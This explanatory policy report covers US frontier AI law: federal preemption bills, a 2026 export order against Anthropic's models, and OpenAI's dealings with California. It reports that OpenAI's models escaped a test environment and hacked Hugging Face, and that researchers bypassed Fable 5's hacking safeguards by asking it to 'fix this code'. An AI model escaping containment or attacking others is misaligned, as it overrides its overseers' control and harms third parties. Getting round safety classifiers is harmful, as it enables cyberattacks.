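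The draft's most ambitious provision was its audit requirement. Each large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, to check whether the company had complied with the act and whether its precautions were adequate. SB 53 requires no audit, and the Illinois audit that begins in 2028 checks compliance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, would license the auditors and could order extra audits after an incident.

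In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies sell or use a finished model.

This distinction is hard to apply. A state might require chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide methods with children, which appears to be a rule about a product. But if a company can comply only by changing how it trains the model, a court might decide that the state is regulating development. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Trahan's office acknowledged that the freeze would displace AB 2013. The draft would therefore have given xAI the relief from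 that law that it had failed to get from the judge in Los Angeles.

### Bullock's case for amending it

Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI published up to then. He still concluded that the freeze would make the draft, as written, do more harm than good.

Bullock's argument for a federal role is about capacity. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but few standards exist for auditing frontier AI, and the state has no explicit power to write them. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who asks awkward questions risks losing the work. A federal agency could set minimum standards and take away the licences of auditors who fell short. It could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which would deal with frameworks like xAI's. Bullock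 wants the federal government to start building this expertise now, because it may need to regulate much more powerful systems within a few years and can't learn how in a few months.

Bullock objects first to the freeze's phrase "specifically regulating", which no earlier federal preemption law had used. Some of the draft's supporters said the phrase would displace only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock would accept that trade, but he doubted that judges would read the phrase so narrowly. He pointed to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban amounted to an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to give. California won *Ross* because Congress had not legislated about the size of pens, as it had about slaughterhouses.

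If courts took the same approach to AI, Bullock expected the freeze to cover AB 2013, Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also cover several states' laws on chatbots and children. He was more worried about laws that states had not yet passed. The existing frontier laws were a first step, and the freeze would prevent states from adding to them until about 2029, while AI systems became much more capable. It would stop laws like California's SB 27.

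Bullock asked the sponsors to narrow the freeze to the subjects that the federal rules covered. The draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law, and he wanted it to also protect those who reported a serious danger that was legal. It fined companies that failed to hire an auditor, and he wanted it to clearly require them to fix what the auditor found.

Other critics rejected the draft more completely. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock thought the Democrats' criticism unfair, because hardly any other bill in Congress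 was as ambitious. The two parties' objections are difficult to satisfy together, because stronger federal duties might win over some Democrats without winning over a Republican who objects to overriding states at all.

### The FRONTIER Act and the stalled Senate talks

Obernolte and Trahan accepted much of the criticism. On 23 July they introduced the frontier part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

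The new bill would override state laws on only three subjects, all connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of the bill, lists child protection, privacy and consumer law among the powers that states would keep. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office reports in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* that the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. Most of SB 53 deals with the three subjects and would probably be overridden. SB 27 might survive, because its limit on research compute is not obviously about any of them.

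The bill would also restrict developers more than any state does. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. A company would count as a large developer if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had $50 million in revenue. The spending threshold is close to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

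The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

Meanwhile, senators were negotiating their own bill. In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, and that it too would override state laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and might not produce a bill before the election.

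### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and AI quickly became an issue in their contest for Senate leader. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates asking for a plan to regulate AI from the first day of the new Congress (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He suggested independent evaluation of models and a select committee on AI, and said the Senate should consider banning AI systems that improve themselves. Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026). One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

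On the same day as Hickenlooper's letter, two House Democrats and a Utah Republican published the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", so California could keep SB 53 and add to it.

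| Proposal | Effect on state law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Three-year freeze on laws about developing models | Sponsors moved its frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Overrides states on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | No reported progress beyond committee |
| Senate draft, September | Overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled in September |
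| SAFE AI Act, November outline | States may go further | Sponsors still drafting the text |

The election makes a federal law more likely, but passing one would still be difficult. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so even then Democrats would need at least four Republican votes, and Trump could still veto the bill. Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI development, while many Democrats want to let them. The FRONTIER Act looks like the most plausible compromise because it pairs a limited override of state laws with federal duties, but the new majority has less reason than before to give up existing state laws.

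### Who can bind developers now

Congress could bind every American frontier developer but hasn't. Federal officials can block exports, freeze assets and ask companies to submit models for testing, but no federal statute requires a frontier developer to have a safety plan or report a dangerous incident. California's SB 53, which is already in force, requires both. For now, it comes closer than any federal law to binding all American frontier developers, though there are doubts about how far it reaches into other states.

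If Congress froze state AI laws without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, general laws would still apply to AI companies. A person harmed by a model could sue for negligence, and a state could prosecute a company for lying to its customers. But these laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and only if someone can prove who caused it. Developers could stop publishing safety frameworks, since nothing would require them to have one. They would no longer have to tell California about a stolen model or the risks of a system they use only internally. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would lose SB 53's protection. The voluntary White House accord would remain.

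A badly timed federal law could produce some of the same results. Under the June draft, a developer would have had up to a year before its first audit, and much would have depended on rules the Commerce Department had yet to write. Bullock noted that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical about AI safety. He thought the statute might still be worth having, because further evidence of danger could make the administration more willing to act, and the statute would give it better legal powers. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

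## The June 2026 export order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to force Anthropic, an American developer, to withdraw its best models, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Export law usually covers goods and know-how going abroad. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

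| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary testing before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic shuts both models down |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
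| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### A voluntary scheme, then an order

The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get it. According to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House first proposed 90 days but shortened the period after worries about American competitiveness. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of model releases. It gave agencies 60 days to design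 the scheme, so none was in place when Anthropic released its models a week later.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. The US and British governments had helped test those safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

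The order came about after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and their report reached the government. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence for any transfer of either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

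Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

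### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict chip sales to China and are run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS usually controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every seller, but it can also privately notify one company that particular exports now need a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that these letters take effect at once, with no public comment, and that BIS had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

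Lutnick cited two powers. The first is a section of the 2018 act that provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second is a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation that covers items at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in China, Russia and a few other countries. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence under that regulation, so an application from Anthropic was unlikely to succeed.

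Export law also applies inside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil has made a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an employer lets an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco read controlled chip designs, it has exported them to India under this rule. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

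### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order applied by nationality, so it covered a French student in Boston as well as a bank in Paris. An order based on location would have been fairly easy to obey, because a website can block most visitors from abroad, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check people's nationality while they used the service.

Many users also reach Claude only through another company's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns that compliance could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that foreign staff use indirectly. Anthropic would have had to rely on thousands of businesses to sort their employees by citizenship. It had no time to arrange this before the penalties applied, so it shut the models down for everyone.

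The order therefore stopped service to Americans for a practical rather than a legal reason. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving customers it knew to be citizens or permanent residents. Under a similar order, a developer that had already checked its customers' identities could keep serving them, and the government would need another power to stop domestic sales.

### Whether using a model is an export

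When a customer sends Claude a question, the model stays on a server and the customer receives only the answer. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things the government might be trying to control. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. They are the clearest case of "technology" under the export rules, but ordinary customers never receive them. The second is answers that contain information needed to build or use a controlled item such as attack software, which might also count as technology. The third is any use of the model at all, which is what the order covered and is the hardest to fit into the rules.

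BIS had previously taken a narrower view. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

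The department could reply that access gives away more than answers. Foreign labs have asked Claude huge numbers of questions and used the answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

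The procedure was also doubtful. The 2018 act ties its emerging-technology controls to a process in which several agencies identify the technology and the public can comment. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The military-intelligence regulation has a different problem because it names a short list of hostile countries, while Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for an order that broad, though they thought the models' reported hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for its fears.

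No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it set aside, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The government could therefore send another such letter. A developer might well win a challenge to it, but its product would be offline during the dispute, which is a strong reason to settle.

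### The disputed danger and Anthropic's complaint about process

Giving the administration's account, David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said the flaw enabled "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic disputes this. It says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, Elly Rostoum reports for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

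Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. The technique amounted to asking the model to "fix this code", which defenders do every day.

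This evidence favours Anthropic, but Anthropic ran the tests and chose the expert. The government published nothing that would let outsiders check its side. It is also unclear what satisfied officials. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. Yet the company also says the department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

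In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government power to stop a release, provided that a statute set out the procedure and made it "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that this order met none of those tests, and that withdrawing a model over one narrow flaw would halt new releases across the industry if officials applied the same standard to every company.

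They reportedly had no plans to do that. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Because the government had published no standard, nobody outside it could tell whether the order was a security measure, a punishment or both.

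To end the dispute, Anthropic promised designated officials expanded access to future models before release, staff to work beside government testers, early copies of its threat reports and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. No federal statute requires a developer to provide any of this.

### GPT-5.6 and the testimony to Congress

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners, a milder form of the treatment Anthropic received. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. About 20 partners got access at first, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving them "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

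Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default". After more government testing, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. A source said the administration had given a green light, but a White House official rejected that description, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

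Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a different impression to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the path in the June executive order. This gives developers good reason to treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "a backdoor licensing regime".

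Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and said the law did not require it. When members asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said the decision was not "based on a phone call". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. In response to calls for proper rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

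Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who wrote to Lutnick in June, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. Its suspension power has a stated ground and a time limit, both of which the export order lacked.

### What the order did not cover

The federal government can stop a San Francisco company's product in one evening, even when it has hundreds of millions of users. Lutnick needed no new law, court order or vote. Officials might use the same powers to keep a company from moving abroad. But the claim that US law could govern frontier AI is mostly about how companies build and test models, which the order barely addressed.

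The order did not stop Anthropic from training a larger model, and the company could have kept using Mythos 5 internally if only citizens and permanent residents had access. The order affected research mainly by excluding staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American labs as high as 70%, and concludes that such a ban shuts out most of a lab's own engineers. That is probably an overstatement, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. A year-long ban could still have badly slowed Anthropic's research, but Lutnick exempted the company's own foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions after two weeks.

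The order also bound only Anthropic. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed available while Fable 5 was offline, although both could find the flaws that had caused the alarm, according to Anthropic's tests. Other American developers learned that the government might act against them, but not what would prompt it to do so. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could publish technical thresholds and place models that cross them in an existing temporary category for new technologies. That would give every American developer the same rule, but the rule would still be about who may use a finished model.

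### The reaction abroad

Foreign customers lost the models overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. The partial relief on 26 June made that dependence clearer, because the approved list consisted of American institutions. Writing for CEPA, Rostoum concluded that allied governments that build their operations on American models depend on a supplier they can't control.

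Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the day after the order and advertised it as having no borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Sakana, a Japanese lab, promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order. The order may well explain the advertising, and perhaps the timing, but Z.ai cannot have trained a large model in a day.

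Z.ai's promise is technically sound, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that a customer has downloaded and runs on its own machines. That doesn't mean GLM-5.2 could do the work of Fable 5. "Frontier capability" is also Sakana's own description of its product.

Evidence that customers switched is much weaker. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But this comparison begins more than a year before the order and does not isolate the weeks after it. OpenRouter's customers can also change models with little effort, unlike a bank that has built its systems around one supplier. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which Graylin and Rosenwasser cite as countries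 building on Qwen, had chosen it before June 2026.

Any effect of the order alone would be hard to measure. The controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so many customers could wait for the controls to end. If a government or company decided to rely less on American AI, the change would probably appear in its next contract, months or years later.

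## OpenAI's reported talk of leaving California

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed moving the company out of California. They feared that the state would use charity law to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company, and were not reacting to an AI safety law. But a company that could easily leave could threaten to do so when bargaining over almost any Californian rule.

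### The dispute over OpenAI's charitable assets

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to making AI that benefits humanity. It later set up a for-profit arm to raise money, and by 2025 it wanted to reorganise around a new for-profit company in which investors could own shares. California's attorney general supervises charities and can take them to court for misusing their assets. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported in January that Attorney General Rob Bonta had asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

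A coalition of charities and labour unions wanted Bonta to go further. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked him to have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits, as regulators had done when health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s. In one such case, Blue Cross of California gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

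OpenAI risked losing about $19 billion in funding, which investors had made conditional on receiving shares in the new company. In May 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, but the opposition continued. SFist, summarising the Journal's unnamed sources, described leaving the state as a "last-ditch" option if Bonta's investigation went badly.

OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). A spokesperson also said there were no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. Both statements could be true even if executives had talked about leaving, so it remains unclear how serious the idea was.

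### The agreement to stay

OpenAI and Bonta settled the matter on 27 October 2025, four weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Asianet Newsable, citing a later Journal report, says chief executive Sam Altman told Bonta on a call that he would not leave the state or sue it if Bonta blocked the restructuring. Bonta had been ready to sue, but agreed not to object to the plan in return for commitments.

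The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires both the nonprofit and the new company to have their headquarters in California. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice, including all material facts, before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the move at OpenAI's expense.

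These terms are weaker than a promise never to leave. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, and its commitment to California is subject to its directors' duties under Delaware law, so the directors could decide that OpenAI's mission required a move. The attorney general has no veto, and the memorandum sets no penalty for leaving. But OpenAI can't leave suddenly without breaking the agreement, and three weeks is long enough for the state to ask a judge to intervene. The San Francisco Superior Court hears any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

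Charity law also gave Bonta some influence over safety. The memorandum confirms that a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own risk limits. SB 53 gives nobody that power. However, the power belongs to OpenAI's directors, not the state. Bonta had this leverage only because OpenAI had started as a charity, so he couldn't have used it to get the same terms from Google or Meta.

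### The warnings about SB 1047

A year earlier, in August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, an AI safety bill, arguing that it would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". OpenAI did not say that it would leave the state itself. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models instead of California.

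Industry groups made similar predictions. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill would encourage technology companies to "flee the state", taking their tax revenue with them. The group objected especially to a requirement that developers certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury.

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the warning a "tired argument" because the bill would have covered any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was headquartered. This is a good answer to the suggestion that companies would incorporate elsewhere, since OpenAI was already a Delaware company and California could still regulate it. It is a weaker answer to Lofgren's other suggestion, because a company can escape a rule on sales by refusing to sell in the state. But the company would then lose a market of about 39 million people,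 many of them in the technology industry.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody found out which companies would have left California. In his veto message, he relied mainly on a different objection, that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

### What companies did after SB 53

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still had their headquarters in California in early December 2026. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before it passed. SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, is in Texas, but it did not move there because of SB 53. It announced the move in 2024, when Elon Musk blamed a California law about schools and pupils' gender identity. Musk had also supported SB 1047.

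In August 2026, a month after its models escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. These rules would apply to OpenAI's internal work, and rules of that kind are the ones a company has the best chance of escaping by moving.

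Bonta then sued OpenAI over the hack on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not on SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, which could cost the company far more than an SB 53 penalty. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI complained that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has, but promised to keep working "constructively" with Bonta's office. OpenAI's published reply didn't mention leaving California.

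This record doesn't prove that the warnings about SB 1047 were wrong. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), SB 1047 would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. SB 53 requires none of these. Technology industry lobbying had also weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). Talk of leaving can influence a law even if no company moves, because legislators may soften the bill as a precaution.

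### What a move to Texas would change

| Matter | With headquarters in California | After a move to Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Company income tax | California taxes 8.84% of the profit linked to Californian sales | Mostly the same, because the tax follows the customers |
| Employees' state income tax | Up to 13.3% | None for employees who move |
| Agreements not to join a competitor | Void in nearly all cases | Enforceable if reasonable |
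| Firing based only on an automated decision | Banned under a new law | No such state ban |
| Charity oversight of OpenAI | California and Delaware | Delaware, and probably California too |
| SB 53 duties for models sold to Californians | Apply | Still apply |
| SB 53 duties for models used only internally | Apply | Harder for California to enforce |

The company would save less tax than its employees would. California taxes a multistate business according to the share of its sales made in California, so moving the head office makes little difference to its tax bill. But an engineer earning $1.5 million a year would save roughly $170,000 in state income tax by moving to Texas.

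Employment law would change more. Engineers in California can quit and join a rival the next day, whereas an employer in Texas can often delay them with a non-compete agreement. OpenAI might like that power, but it would make the company's offers less attractive to recruits. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, no other state has an equivalent to California's new rule on automated firing decisions. Newsom has since signed it, as Hale (2026) reported in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. Employees who stayed in California would normally keep both protections.

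Leaving California probably wouldn't have saved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. California claims the power to supervise out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, and OpenAI's nonprofit did both. OpenAI might have challenged that claim in court. In its reply to the coalition's petition, OpenAI (2025) mentioned disputes over the reach of Bonta's authority and whether California or Delaware law applied, but did not argue them in detail. Even if it had won, it would still have faced a separate review by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. She obtained a promise of advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

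### The cost of obeying compared with the cost of moving

SB 53 alone gives a large developer little reason to leave California, because its penalties are small relative to revenue. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. The law's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.03% of OpenAI's average quarterly revenue that year.

Complying with the law costs OpenAI more than one penalty, but still very little relative to its revenue. Suppose it employs 25 people full-time on its safety framework and reports, at $600,000 a year each including overheads, and spends another $5 million a year on lawyers and outside evaluators. The total is $20 million a year, or $5 million a quarter, about 0.15% of revenue. The same spending would be 4% of revenue for a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million a year, although a smaller company could probably comply with fewer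 people.

Suppose OpenAI asks 2,000 employees to move to Texas and 10% refuse. If replacing each of those 200 costs $1.5 million, about what the company reportedly paid in stock per employee in 2025, OpenAI loses $300 million. That would pay for 15 years of compliance or 300 maximum penalties. The $300 million doesn't include new offices or any delay to research, which could cost more.

The assumed 10% refusal rate may be too low. When the US Department of Agriculture moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City in 2019, more than 60% of the staff ordered to go declined or did not answer by the deadline. Those employees had little notice and no tax saving on a seven-figure income, so OpenAI would probably keep a larger share. But even if only 1% of the 2,000 refused, replacing them would cost $30 million, more than a year of compliance would cost.

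OpenAI wouldn't save the $20 million by moving, either, because it would need most of the same paperwork to keep selling in California, New York and Illinois.

The $19 billion at stake in the charity dispute was more than 60 times the assumed cost of losing staff, so OpenAI could have afforded to leave California if that would have secured the money. The threat to leave was weak because moving probably wouldn't have got the company out of the dispute.

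### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied for decades whether strict environmental rules drive factories to places with laxer rules, known as pollution havens. One of the strongest studies is Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002). Clean Air Act amendments in the 1970s imposed stricter rules on factories in counties that failed federal air-quality standards. Greenstone used 1.75 million observations of individual factories to compare how polluting industries grew in these counties and elsewhere, using cleaner industries to account for local economic conditions.

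Over 15 years, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output (in 1987 dollars) in polluting industries, relative to the other counties. The lost jobs were only about 3% of American manufacturing employment at the time, and the figure overstates the national loss because some of the work moved to counties with laxer rules. California would still lose any jobs that moved to another state, such as Texas.

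The study measures gradual changes in where industries grow, such as when factories open elsewhere or expand more slowly. A frontier developer might likewise keep its San Francisco headquarters but open its next research office in Austin. No company left California in SB 53's first year, but that doesn't rule out this kind of gradual shift.

The comparison has an important limit. A factory that moved to a lax county could sell its products anywhere without meeting the stricter county's rules, but moving to Texas would not free an AI developer from SB 53. Steelworks and chemical plants also depend less on a small group of specialists who can easily find another job nearby.

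*The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017), by Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson, studies people more like AI researchers. They used patent records from 1977 to 2010 to compare the most prolific American inventors' moves between states with changes in state taxes. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the flow of these inventors towards it eventually rose by about 1.8%. State corporate taxes had an effect of similar size.

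Top researchers therefore respond to money, and California would be unwise to assume that they will always stay. But the tax gap with Texas is much older than SB 53, and the AI industry still grew up around San Francisco. The study also measures changes in how many people move each year, not the share of all inventors who move. SB 53 doesn't reduce engineers' pay, so it should affect their moves much less than a noticeable tax rise would.

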